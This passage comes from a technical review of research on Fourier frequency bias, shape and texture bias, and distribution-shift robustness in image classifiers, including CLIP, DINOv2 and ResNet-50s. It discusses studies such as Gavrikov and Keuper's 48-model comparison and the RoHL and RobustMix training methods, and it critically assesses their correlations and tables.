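Three such groups can easily produce a high R². Suppose the mixtures average 45, 58 and 73 per cent for the three models, with a standard deviation of 3 points within each group. A measure that was 1 for every mixture of the first model, 2 for the second and 3 for the third would have an R² of 0.93, even though it could not predict which of a model's mixtures was more robust. An unrelated measure has a one-in-three chance of ranking three models in order of accuracy or in exactly the reverse order. On CIFAR-10, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues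 avoided this problem by fitting each architecture separately, but they pooled the three CLIP architectures.

ID accuracy is at a disadvantage in this comparison. Fine-tuning raised ViT-B/32's ImageNet accuracy by 12.5 points but lowered its average accuracy under shift by 4.5 points, so ID accuracy is a misleading predictor when comparing a zero-shot model with its fine-tuned version. A measure that fine-tuning barely changed would do better than ID accuracy just by separating large models from small ones.

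The Jacobian norm is a useful check because it does not involve Fourier amplitudes. Within the CLIP set, it had an R² of 0.62 to 0.75 on every shift in the table except ImageNetV2, and it did better than ID accuracy on six of the eight shifts. Its slopes round to zero but seem to be positive, which would mean that more sensitive models were more accurate under shift. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a smaller norm should protect a model against random disturbances. So it seems that an R² of about 0.7 can arise within this set without any plausible mechanism. The amplitude and phase measures did better than that, but the baseline for judging them is well above zero.

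Fridovich-Keil and colleagues nevertheless hypothesise that CLIP models are robust because changes in Fourier amplitude and phase affect them less. They were more confident in an earlier version of the paper, where they mentioned only amplitude and wrote that the correlation "helps answer why CLIP models are more robust".

Adding phase makes the hypothesis harder to understand. A robust model should ignore amplitude changes because the object is still there, but there is no obvious benefit in giving the same answer once phase changes have destroyed the object. The researchers note that human vision tolerates both kinds of change to some extent, so resistance to the early part of a phase path could still be useful. Alternatively, models with generally stable predictions may score well on both paths.

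The results also give little support to the idea that a model handles a shift better when its frequency bias matches that shift. The amplitude fraction predicted accuracy on contrast, a low-frequency corruption, about as well as accuracy on Gaussian noise, which suggests a general resistance to disturbances. The case for frequency would be much stronger if one CLIP model did better on low-frequency shifts, another did better on high-frequency ones, and their sensitivities differed to match. Testing this on natural shifts would first require knowing which frequencies they disturb. *Models Out Of Line* gives power spectra for CIFAR-10.1 and the CIFAR-10 corruptions but not for sketches, renditions or ObjectNet.

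Even if these objections were answered, the R² values in the table would show only how well each measure predicts OOD accuracy, not how well it predicts effective robustness. A more direct test would correlate the path measures with effective robustness, separately for each CLIP architecture.

### Training data and consistently predictive features

The most obvious alternative explanation of CLIP's robustness is its training data. Web images presumably include many drawings, paintings and unusual photographs, so a sketch of a lemon may be more familiar to CLIP than to a model trained only on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues see the success of CLIP and similar models as a sign that large, varied training sets are a promising route to robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* also attributes CLIP's robustness to its training data.

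Varied training data could also produce the correlations in *Models Out Of Line*. Images from many cameras, styles and websites differ in their amplitude spectra, so training on them may make a model less sensitive to amplitude. This low sensitivity might cause some of the robustness, or it might be a side effect of learning better features. Fine-tuning on ImageNet would expose the model to less varied images, which could weaken both its robustness and its insensitivity to amplitude. To separate these possibilities, one could train similar models on more and less varied data and check whether amplitude sensitivity still predicts robustness among models trained on the same data. One could also change a CLIP model's frequency bias directly and measure whether its robustness changes.

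A more recent argument concerns what the training objective rewards. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compare ordinary classifiers with generative ones. An ordinary classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), how likely each image is for a given label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) p(y).

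An ordinary classifier can fit most of its training examples with a feature that just happens to accompany the label. Once it classifies those examples confidently, it learns little more from them. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, so it keeps learning from the other features. Li and colleagues argue that it then gives most weight to "consistently predictive" features, those that agree with the label as often as possible.

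They tested this with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Used as a generative classifier, such a model tries to remove noise from an image under each possible label and chooses the label that gives the smallest error. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. The generative classifier scored 69.4 per cent on the group with the lowest accuracy, against 50.5 for an ordinary classifier, but its average was slightly lower (91.2 against 92.4). On tissue images from a hospital not in the training data, it scored 90.8 per cent against 78.3. It did better under shift on all five benchmarks, but showed clear effective robustness on only two, and perhaps on a third. On the other two, it was more accurate both in and out of distribution and stayed on the usual trend line.

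All of these models were trained from scratch on the same data as the classifiers they were compared with, so effective robustness can be obtained without varied web data. Li and colleagues also found that adding a general image- or text-modelling objective does not have the same effect. On a text benchmark, a model trained on both p(x) and p(y|x) scored 35.4 per cent on its worst group, compared with 35.7 per cent for a model trained on p(y|x) alone and 61.4 per cent for one trained on p(x|y).

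A simple linear case connects this argument to frequency. Linear discriminant analysis, a generative classifier, models each class as a Gaussian with the same covariance. If the frequencies of an image vary independently, the classifier's weight on frequency k is proportional to μ̂(k)/P(k), as in the analysis of noise training. The classifier therefore gives more weight to any frequency, low or high, whose content differs reliably between the classes. On this view, a frequency bias results from which features predict the label consistently in the training data, and the robustness comes from that consistency.

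Li and colleagues tested the linear generative classifier on artificial data with one genuine feature, one misleading feature that agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time, and many noisy ones. With as few as 16 training examples, the classifier put almost no weight on the misleading feature, while logistic regression needed thousands of examples to stop relying on that feature. But when they increased the standard deviation of the genuine feature from 0.15 to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution, so its advantage depends on the genuine feature being more consistent than the misleading one.

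Li and colleagues tested neither CLIP nor frequency, so applying this argument to CLIP requires an extra inference. CLIP learns to match images with captions rather than to model whole images. Distinguishing one caption from many others may require more features than choosing a class label, which could discourage shortcuts in a similar way. But the analogy is loose, and CLIP could still match many images with their captions by using accidental cues.

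### Frequency information in CLIP and DINOv2 features

None of these correlations shows what CLIP's internal features contain. To investigate this, Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, tried to recover an image's frequency content from a frozen model's features. They studied two CLIP models and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without captions.

They took 10,000 images each from ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They converted each image to greyscale, divided its spectrum into 12 rings, and calculated each ring's share of the total power, leaving out the average brightness. They fitted a linear probe, a regression that predicts one of these shares from the model's features. The correlation between predicted and actual shares on unseen images measures how accessible the information is. The table gives the average correlation over the 12 rings on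 ImageNet.

| Stage | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch embedding, averaged over patches | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Middle layer | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Last layer | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Final output | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Across all 12 rings, frequency information was most accessible in the middle layers and less accessible near the end. The low values at the start are harder to interpret. Kitessa and Zhao suggest that the patch embedding acts as a low-pass filter. But the embedding is linear, so averaging its output over all patches is almost the same as applying it to the average patch. Most fine detail cancels in that average, even if the embedding preserves it in each patch.

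CLIP's last step is a learned linear projection that makes image features comparable with text features. To test whether it removes particular frequencies, Kitessa and Zhao compared it with random projections to the same number of dimensions. The loss of accessible information was nearly the same at every frequency, so the projection seems to compress the features without favouring low or high frequencies. If CLIP has a frequency bias, the projection probably doesn't cause it.

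DINOv2 lost more, especially at low and middle frequencies. However, the comparison was between the average of all patch tokens and a single token that collects information from the whole image, both taken from the same layer. The loss therefore comes from how the patches are summarised, not from further processing.

These measurements don't show that CLIP uses the frequencies that a probe can recover. For example, a feature might respond to grass, and pictures of grass have a lot of fine texture. The probe could then predict high-frequency power from that feature, even if the model had no separate representation of frequency. A linear probe can also miss information in the model that only a nonlinear method can extract.

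The results do rule out an extreme version of the amplitude hypothesis, in which CLIP is robust because its features discard all information about amplitudes. The power shares are calculated from squared amplitudes, and the linear probe could partly predict them from CLIP's final output. The classifier might not use that information when it matches a picture with a caption, but the probe cannot test this.

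Connecting accessible frequencies with robustness would require comparing models that differ in robustness. Kitessa and Zhao included neither a fine-tuned CLIP model nor a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet labels, and they did not measure accuracy on shifted images. The mixtures of zero-shot and fine-tuned weights would suit such a test if each comparison used a single architecture.

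## Forty-eight versions of one network, trained differently

Correlations across the CLIP models are hard to interpret because those models differ in size and architecture as well as in training. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, removed the first two differences by testing 48 ResNet-50 networks trained without images from outside ImageNet, so only the training method varied. They checked whether measures of frequency reliance, texture bias and noise sensitivity correlated with accuracy on ten benchmarks.

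### One architecture and seven kinds of training

Architecture can affect both which frequencies a network uses and how accurate it is under shift, so a mix of transformers and convolutional networks can show a correlation between frequency use and accuracy even if neither architecture shows one on its own. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore compared only ResNet-50s, excluding even those with a different activation function. They report that many correlations from earlier studies disappeared when all the models had the same architecture.

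The 48 models fall into seven groups:

- One baseline uses the original ResNet-50 recipe.
- Fifteen come from adversarial training with different budgets (the largest change allowed to an image). One has a budget of zero, which amounts to ordinary training.
- Twelve use data augmentation, such as AugMix or added noise.
- Six use contrastive learning, which first trains the network without labels to give similar encodings to altered copies of the same image.
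- Ten use newer general-purpose recipes that mostly raise accuracy on ImageNet.
- Three trained wholly or partly on stylised images, in which artistic filters have replaced the original textures.
- One has convolution filters that kept their random starting values.

Gavrikov and Keuper sorted the benchmarks into four groups and averaged accuracy within each. The in-distribution group contains the ImageNet validation set, a relabelled version of it, and ImageNetV2, which Miller and colleagues had counted as out of distribution. The robustness group contains ImageNet-C, a second set of synthetic corruptions, and the hard photographs of ImageNet-A. The concept group contains renditions, sketches and stylised images. The fourth group consists of a weak adversarial attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Gavrikov and Keuper ran every test themselves with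 the same image processing, because published results had used inconsistent procedures.

### Two scores from filtered images

Both frequency measures use filtered accuracy, the share of correct answers on images with part of their spectrum removed. The low-frequency measure is

L = ¼ Σ acc(low-pass at c) / acc(clean),

where the cutoff c takes the values 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. The high-frequency measure H is the same average for high-pass filters. In a 224-pixel image, the low-pass filters keep waves of up to about 11, 22, 33 and 44 cycles in each direction, and the high-pass filters remove them.

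Gavrikov and Keuper call L low-frequency bias and H high-frequency bias. Both concern which frequencies a network relies on. A high L means the network performs well without fine detail, and a high H means it performs well without the smooth layout. The two are not opposite ends of one scale, because a network that can use either fine detail or smooth layout alone will score well on both.

The eight models in the table show the range. The last column gives shape bias, which runs from 0 for a network that classifies by texture to 1 for one that classifies by shape.

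| Training | Clean ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Under attack (%) | L | H | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.2 | 41.1 | 18.4 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| DINO (contrastive group) | 75.3 | 39.6 | 13.3 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | 31.0 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| PRIME (augmentation) | 76.9 | 55.3 | 30.8 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8 | 59.5 | 40.4 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
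| Stylised images only | 60.2 | 39.8 | 12.3 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Adversarial, budget 1 | 72.0 | 38.8 | 66.4 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Adversarial, budget 8 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 52.6 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.72 |

Dividing by clean accuracy makes models with different accuracies comparable, but it can mislead. The last network has a higher L than the baseline, 0.78 against 0.63. Multiplying L by clean accuracy, however, shows that it classifies about 43 per cent of the low-pass images correctly, against 48 per cent for the baseline. Its L is higher only because adversarial training lowered its accuracy on ordinary images so much.

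### Correlations across all 48 models

Gavrikov and Keuper measured each relationship with Spearman's rank correlation. One ranks the n models by a frequency measure and again by accuracy, and takes the difference dᵢ between the two ranks of each model. Without ties, the correlation is

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation r is 1 if the two orders agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The relationship need not be a straight line, but it must go in one direction, so a curve that rises and then falls can give an r near zero.

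To judge whether a correlation could be due to chance, they used a permutation test. This shuffles one of the two lists many times, recalculates r each time, and counts how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as strong as the real one. They treated a share below 5 per cent as significant. With 48 models, an r of about 0.29 in either direction is significant. With only the 15 adversarially trained models, r must reach about 0.52, so the lack of a significant correlation in that group is weak evidence that none exists.

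Across all 48 models, L did not correlate meaningfully with in-distribution accuracy or with accuracy on the robustness or concept groups. It did correlate with adversarial robustness, which Gavrikov and Keuper consider intuitive because attacks on ImageNet models mostly alter high frequencies.

H correlated moderately to strongly with performance on all four kinds of benchmark, negatively for adversarial robustness and positively for the other three. Networks that could classify some images from fine detail alone therefore tended to generalise better on those three, which is some evidence against the idea that dependence on fine detail makes networks fragile. The scatter plots weaken this evidence, because accuracy rises steeply as H increases from zero, then levels off or falls.

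Only six of the 48 models have an H above 0.02. For a network with 77 per cent clean accuracy, an H of 0.02 means classifying about 1.5 per cent of the high-pass images correctly. The strongest model recognised only 9 per cent of images from this band, according to the paper's discussion, although the paper's table gives PRIME an H of 0.13, which would be about 10 per cent. Much of the ranking therefore depends on tiny differences. Most of the adversarially trained networks are at the bottom. Gavrikov and Keuper also suspect that some of the benefit comes from frequency shortcuts, which predict the label only because of a quirk in the dataset, but add that so many different test sets are unlikely to share the same quirk.

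The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has the highest L of all 48, the second-highest H, and the highest accuracy on ImageNet-C. It is more robust than the baseline to losing either end of the spectrum, so a shift in reliance from one end to the other cannot describe it. Yin and colleagues found similar evidence in their experiments, where AutoAugment improved performance on both noise and contrast.

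### Adversarially trained models and the rest

Among the 33 models trained without adversarial training, L correlates moderately with accuracy on the robustness group, the concept group and the adversarial attack, but not with accuracy in distribution. This pattern was not visible in the analysis of all 48 models because adversarial training raises L and lowers accuracy on corruptions. The first five networks in the table have nearly equal clean accuracy, but the three with the highest L do much better on ImageNet-C than the other two.

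A frequency explanation of effective robustness requires a link like this one, with accuracy under shift but not with accuracy in distribution. However, the variance is large, and part of the link may arise because the score and the benchmark partly measure the same ability. The score uses a low-pass filter, which is a kind of blur, and ImageNet-C contains several blurs. The best networks also used augmentations meant to improve robustness to corruptions, which could raise both the score and the accuracy without one causing the other. DINO's L is far below the baseline's, but its accuracy on ImageNet-C is only 1.5 points lower.

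Among adversarially trained models, the relationships between L and accuracy are curved. As the budget increases from 0 to 1 to 8, L rises from 0.62 to 0.74 to 0.78. Accuracy on renditions rises from 35.8 to 41.0 per cent and then falls to 34.8. Accuracy under attack rises from 18.9 to 66.4 per cent and then falls to 52.6, while accuracy on ImageNet-C falls throughout, from 40.9 to 38.8 to 28.8 per cent. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that some low-frequency reliance helps with new concepts and with attacks, but that too much is harmful.

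Those 15 models cannot establish that frequency is responsible. They share every training setting except the adversary's, so they are almost one model trained at 15 levels of a single setting. Any property that changes steadily with that setting would follow the same curve against accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge this uniformity and say that their data can neither prove nor reject a causal link.

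Averaging the benchmarks also makes the study a poor test of the frequency account's most distinctive prediction, that a network that ignores high frequencies should do better on noise and worse on fog. ImageNet-C averages these corruptions with many others, so the gains and losses could cancel, and L would then show no correlation even if the account were correct. The result across all 48 models does count against a broader claim, that low-frequency reliance makes networks robust in general. Averaging causes a similar problem in the concept group, where training only on stylised images raises the average by 21 points over the baseline, but 18 of those points come from the stylised benchmark itself.

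The filter scores also measure which frequencies a network relies on, whereas the damage done by added noise depends on which frequencies it is sensitive to. A better test would compare Fourier heat maps of the same 48 networks with their accuracy on each corruption separately. It would also help to correlate the scores with effective robustness, which adjusts for ImageNet accuracy, because ImageNet accuracy had an average correlation of 0.79 with accuracy on the other benchmarks, excluding stylised images and the attack.

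An appendix extends the comparison to ViT-B/16 transformers trained only on standard ImageNet. They come from five sources, including masked autoencoders (networks that learn by filling in hidden patches) and sharpness-aware minimisation. Gavrikov and Keuper present the results as scatter plots and say they are in line with those for ResNet-50. This suggests that the weak correlations are not limited to convolutional networks, but the appendix is much less detailed than the main analysis.

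### Texture, shape and low frequencies

Many researchers describe the same concern about fine detail in terms of texture. Geirhos and colleagues introduced the standard test, known as cue conflict, in 2018. An algorithm for transferring artistic style combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. If a network gives the shape's label to n_s images and the texture's label to n_t, its shape bias is

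n_s / (n_s + n_t).

People score about 0.96, and the baseline ResNet-50 scores 0.21. The original study argued that a stronger shape bias improves robustness.

In the larger comparison, shape bias had a strong negative correlation with in-distribution accuracy. Among networks that were not adversarially trained, it correlated only with accuracy on concepts, and only moderately. Adversarially trained networks did best on concepts and under attack when their shape bias was near 0.5. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that, among networks trained with different augmentations, those with more shape bias were usually more robust to changes of style and less robust to noise. Averaging over both kinds of shift would hide this pattern.

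Shape bias and L have a rank correlation of 0.66, but they are far from equivalent. The network trained only on stylised images has a shape bias of 0.81 and an L of 0.56, while the baseline has a lower shape bias, 0.21, and a higher L, 0.63. A sharp outline contains many frequencies, so a network can recognise shapes from fine edges. A coarse texture, such as a zebra's stripes, can lie at fairly low frequencies. In the filter tests, training on stylised images alone lowered accuracy at low frequencies and raised it at middle frequencies.

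The cue-conflict test has also drawn criticism. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the test images with the texture removed from the background. Without any retraining, this change raised ordinary networks' shape-bias scores about as much as training on stylised images did. The score therefore partly reflects how much of the image the texture fills.

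Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured how much networks rely on each cue by suppressing one at a time instead of putting two in conflict. They used 800 images from 16 broad classes. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. They suppressed shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for global shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

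| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94 | 62 | 87 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 |

The basic ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture, and a better training recipe greatly reduced its dependence on local shape without changing the architecture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias. Their figures probably understate the use of texture. The filter left about half of the high-frequency energy in place, and a ResNet-50 already classified most of the images with great confidence, perhaps because they contain several cues that are each enough to identify the object.

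The same tests gave different results for ResNet-50s trained on other kinds of images. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images lost much more accuracy without texture, and several trained on medical images lost more without colour. These differences suggest that the training data largely determine which image content a network uses.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, repeated part of the fixed-architecture comparison with 32 ResNet-50s. They object to measuring shape bias as a ratio because a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. They built 6,000 images that each contain either a pure outline or a pure texture, and scored each network by how high it ranked the correct label among all classes.

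With the old test, Kim and colleagues found, as Gavrikov and Keuper had, that networks with more texture bias were more accurate on ImageNet. With the new images and score, networks with more shape bias were more accurate instead. Adversarial training significantly increased shape bias on the old test (p = 0.00005) but had no significant effect on the new one (p = 0.49). Kim and colleagues validated the new test partly by checking that it gave the results they expected from each training method, so its results are not independent of those expectations. They did not repeat the frequency measurements or measure accuracy under shift, so the results for L and H still depend on the 2024 study.

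### Critical-band masking

Critical-band masking, a method from research on human hearing and vision, measures sensitivity rather than reliance. It adds noise in one narrow frequency band at a time and finds the noise strength at which recognition fails.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, gave this test to 14 people and 76 networks. They converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, reduced the contrast to 20 per cent, and added noise in seven bands, each one octave wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency). The noise had four strengths, and the task was to choose among 16 broad classes. For each band they found the strength at which accuracy fell to 50 per cent, and then fitted a bell curve across the bands,

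f(x) = A exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²),

where x numbers the bands from 0 to 6 and f is higher where weaker noise is enough. The fit gives the centre frequency, 1.75 × 2^μ cycles per image, and the bandwidth, 2σ√(ln 4) octaves, which is the width of the curve at half its height. The third property, peak noise sensitivity, comes from the height A.

The human curve was 1.00 octave wide, from roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image, and noise outside that range barely affected people's recognition. The noise bands were themselves an octave wide, so the test could hardly have detected a much narrower curve. Every network's curve was wider, from 2.3 octaves for a ViT to 6.0 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so noise that people could ignore still caused the networks to fail.

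Networks with narrower bands had more shape bias. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29 per cent of the variance in shape bias, and all three properties together accounted for 51 per cent. Across all 76 networks, the properties predicted adversarial robustness poorly. Among the adversarially trained networks, they accounted for 66 per cent of the variance in robustness, but networks with wider bands were more robust. Adversarial training thus made networks more robust to attacks and less like people in their sensitivity to noise. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing the band might improve robustness, but their correlation for adversarially trained networks does not support this.

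Gavrikov and Keuper applied a modified version of the test to their 48 networks. They used all 50,000 validation images and all 1,000 classes, and divided each network's accuracy by its accuracy on low-contrast images without noise. Without this last step, many networks fell below 50 per cent accuracy before any noise was added, and the fit then gave the baseline an impossible bandwidth of 11,295 octaves.

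Of the earlier correlations with adversarial robustness, the one with bandwidth held up best, and networks with wider bands were again more robust to attack. Narrower bands, however, correlated strongly with higher accuracy, both in distribution and on corruptions. Centre frequency was unrelated to every benchmark, even among adversarially trained models. Peak noise sensitivity correlated somewhat with accuracy, but most networks scored close to 1, so Gavrikov and Keuper doubt that it is a useful measure.

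Bandwidth is also a coarse measure. More than ten networks, from AugMix to DINO, share the same value of 4.74 octaves, presumably because the test uses so few noise strengths. With the original form of the test, the only reasonable correlations were among adversarially trained models. The strongest evidence from critical-band masking therefore again comes from a group in which one training setting changes many properties at once.

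### Training networks towards the human band

Robustness could correlate almost perfectly with the human band without the band affecting it. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found such a case and tested it by intervention. The study began with networks trained to classify images while matching recordings of human brain activity. Matching later stages of the brain's visual system had made the networks more robust to adversarial attacks.

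They estimated each network's sensitivity from the spectrum of the perturbations that fooled it. Among the guided and control networks, the more robust ones tended to have a larger share of perturbation power in the human band (28 to 56 cycles), with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles and −0.81 for those from 56 to 112 cycles.

Next, they trained new networks, without brain recordings, to rely on one band or the other. In 30 or 50 per cent of the training images, they scrambled the phases of every frequency outside the chosen band, so the object was visible only in that band. Perturbation spectra confirmed that the networks' sensitivity had shifted towards the chosen frequencies.

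Networks steered towards the human band were less robust than ordinarily trained ones, and stronger steering reduced robustness further. Steering towards low frequencies improved robustness modestly at most, although it changed the spectra far more than brain guidance had. Steering towards both bands together, which most closely matched the brain-guided networks' profile, also reduced robustness.

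Scrambling phases may have side effects, since it makes many training images hard to recognise, and the experiment covers adversarial attacks but not natural shifts. Even so, a network can acquire much of a robust network's frequency profile without becoming robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues conclude that the guided networks' profile is probably a by-product of more human-like representations. They found that scrambling only the human band reduced robustness less than scrambling only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles.

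## Methods that change a model's frequency bias

Frequency bias and robustness can be correlated because a third factor, such as varied training data, affects both. Changing a network's frequency bias helps to test for this. If the network's robustness stays the same, the bias was probably not what made similar networks robust.

The opposite result is harder to interpret, because no known training method changes frequency bias alone. Blurring or mixing the training images also makes them more varied. Smoother activation functions also change how steeply the output responds to every kind of input. Most methods also change in-distribution accuracy, which by itself predicts much of the accuracy under shift.

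The same change in frequency bias can make a model more or less robust, depending on whether it comes from lowering sensitivity in one band or raising it in the other. In the linear model with squared weights of 1 in the low band and 4 in the high band, lowering the high-band value to 1 removes the tilt. If clean scores stay the same, the variance of the score change falls from 4.1 to 1.1 under the high-frequency shift and from 1.4 to 1.1 under the low-frequency one. Raising the low-band value to 4 also removes the tilt, but the variance rises to 4.4 under both shifts. Both changes produce the same ratio of low- to high-frequency sensitivity, so a change in this ratio is not enough to predict robustness.

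### A mixture of two frequency experts

Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, combined two networks with different weaknesses, a high-frequency expert and a low-frequency expert, into a classifier called RoHL. Each expert is named for the corruptions it should withstand, so the high-frequency expert is the one trained to be less sensitive to high frequencies.

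Both experts first train with AugMix. On the full ImageNet they also use DeepAugment, which alters photographs by passing them through image-processing networks with disturbed weights. The high-frequency expert has an extra penalty on the total variation of its first layer's feature maps. For a map with values x(i, j), this is

TV(x) = Σ ( |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| + |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)| ).

RoHL averages the class probabilities from two networks, a high-frequency expert and a low-frequency expert. The high-frequency expert has a penalty that sums the absolute differences between neighbouring values. A row of values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 adds 4 to the sum, while 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 adds only 1, so the penalty discourages rapid oscillation but adds little for a single sharp edge. This expert then trains briefly on images with Gaussian noise and slight Gaussian blur. The low-frequency expert has no penalty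 and trains briefly on images with altered contrast.

Used alone, the penalty lowered the average corruption error of an 18-layer ResNet from 40.9 to 35.9 per cent on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, although the network had not trained on noise or blur. As the frequency account predicts, errors fell on all the high-frequency corruptions and rose on low-frequency ones such as brightness, contrast and fog. Some of that rise may be a general loss of accuracy, since the error on clean images also rose, from 11.8 to 14.8 per cent. Saikia and colleagues mostly inferred the networks' biases from these same errors, so the experiment does not link robustness to an independent measure of frequency bias.

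Training on altered contrast lowered errors on fog, frost and brightness and left the clean error unchanged. Yin and colleagues had found that training on noise with fog's power spectrum made a network worse on fog. The difference supports the idea that fog does harm partly by lowering contrast, which contrast training reproduces and random noise does not. However, contrast training also reduced errors on some kinds of noise and increased them on blur, which a simple trade-off between low- and high-frequency robustness would not do.

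Specialisation accounted for little of the mixture's improvement. On the 100-class subset, two AugMix networks together had a corruption error of 39.1 per cent. Training both on noise, blur and contrast as well lowered it by 10.1 points, to 29.0. Giving noise and blur to one network and contrast to the other lowered it by a further 0.6 points, to 28.4. Adding the total-variation penalty to the noise-and-blur network lowered it by another 2.5 points, to 25.9.

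The next table gives results for ResNet-50s on the full ImageNet. Corruption errors are scaled so that AlexNet's are 100, and lower is better. The middle column shows RoHL with the penalty but without the final training on noise, blur and contrast.

| | Two identical networks | RoHL, penalty only | Full RoHL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 43 | 41 | 36 |
| Impulse noise | 42 | 39 | 34 |
| Defocus blur | 48 | 46 | 45 |
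| Glass blur | 63 | 57 | 55 |
| Motion blur | 49 | 47 | 56 |
| Zoom blur | 61 | 58 | 66 |
| Snow | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Fog | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Brightness | 50 | 49 | 47 |
| Contrast | 46 | 46 | 35 |
| JPEG compression | 59 | 57 | 50 |
| Mean of all 15 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 47.9 |
| Clean error (%) | 24.0 | 23.6 | 22.7 |

More than half of full RoHL's net gain comes from the three kinds of noise and contrast. The experts had trained on Gaussian noise and altered contrast, so these gains are weak evidence that RoHL helps with unfamiliar corruptions. Full RoHL was no better than two identical networks on fog or snow, and it was worse on motion and zoom blur. The version with only the penalty improved on both blurs, which suggests the final training caused the losses. A network that has learned to handle a small, even blur may not handle a long streak.

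RoHL also helped on traffic photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, where its average error was 14.5 per cent, against 16.2 per cent for two identical networks. The improvement was smaller on shifts that are not corruptions. The error fell by 1.5 points on ObjectNet, but it also fell by 1.3 points on ordinary ImageNet images, so there is little sign of effective robustness.

### Mixing and penalising frequency bands

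RobustMix changes the training images and their labels together. Ngnawé, Heek and colleagues (2023), in *Robustmix*, started from Mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. RobustMix splits the images into a low and a high band at a random cutoff and blends each band in its own proportion. If λ_L and λ_H are the shares of the first image in the two bands, the weight of its label is

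w = λ_c λ_L + (1 − λ_c) λ_H,

where λ_c is the fraction of the images' energy in the low band. Suppose this fraction is 0.95, and the first image supplies 80 per cent of the low band and 10 per cent of the high band. Its label then has a weight of 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.765. The network learns that fine detail should affect its answer only slightly, because fine detail contains little energy.

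With a ResNet-50, RobustMix lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 78.1 to 61.2, while Mixup lowered it to 67.5. RobustMix's advantage over Mixup on corrupted images did not come from higher clean accuracy, which was 76.3 per cent with ordinary training, 77.1 with RobustMix and 78.2 with Mixup. When Ngnawé and colleagues removed high frequencies from the test images, the RobustMix network kept more of its accuracy than the Mixup network, which indicates that it relied on them less.

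They also trained variants to find out which part of the method mattered. When they set the label weight by the cutoff frequency instead of by energy, the corruption error rose to 67.7, about the same as for Mixup. The gain therefore depends on giving fine detail little weight in the label, not just on mixing the bands separately. When they kept the energy weighting but took each band whole from a different image, the error rose to 75.3 and clean accuracy fell to 68.6 per cent, so the weighting works only in combination with ordinary blending. Their corruption results are averages, which could hide higher error on fog or contrast.

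Two other augmentations also recombine the frequency components of images. Amplitude-phase recombination, which Guangyao Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021, replaces an image's Fourier amplitudes with those of another image, or of an altered copy of itself, and keeps its phases and label. HybridAugment++, which Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu proposed in 2023, combines the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of another and keeps the label of the first. It also recombines amplitudes and phases within the low-frequency part. Both methods improved results on common corruptions, but they also make the training images much more varied, so the gains alone do not show that a change in frequency bias was responsible. Learning to ignore amplitudes offers no obvious protection against elastic stretching, which changes the phases.

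Krishnamachari and colleagues left the images alone and changed the training loss. Their measure of sensitivity is the share Pₖ of the input gradient's power at each distance k from zero frequency. Training minimises

L = L_classification + λ L_frequency,

where the second term adds up the shares in the bands that the network should ignore. For a low-frequency bias in images N pixels wide, it is the sum of Pₖ over all k above N/6. Another version rewards a network for spreading its sensitivity evenly across the spectrum.

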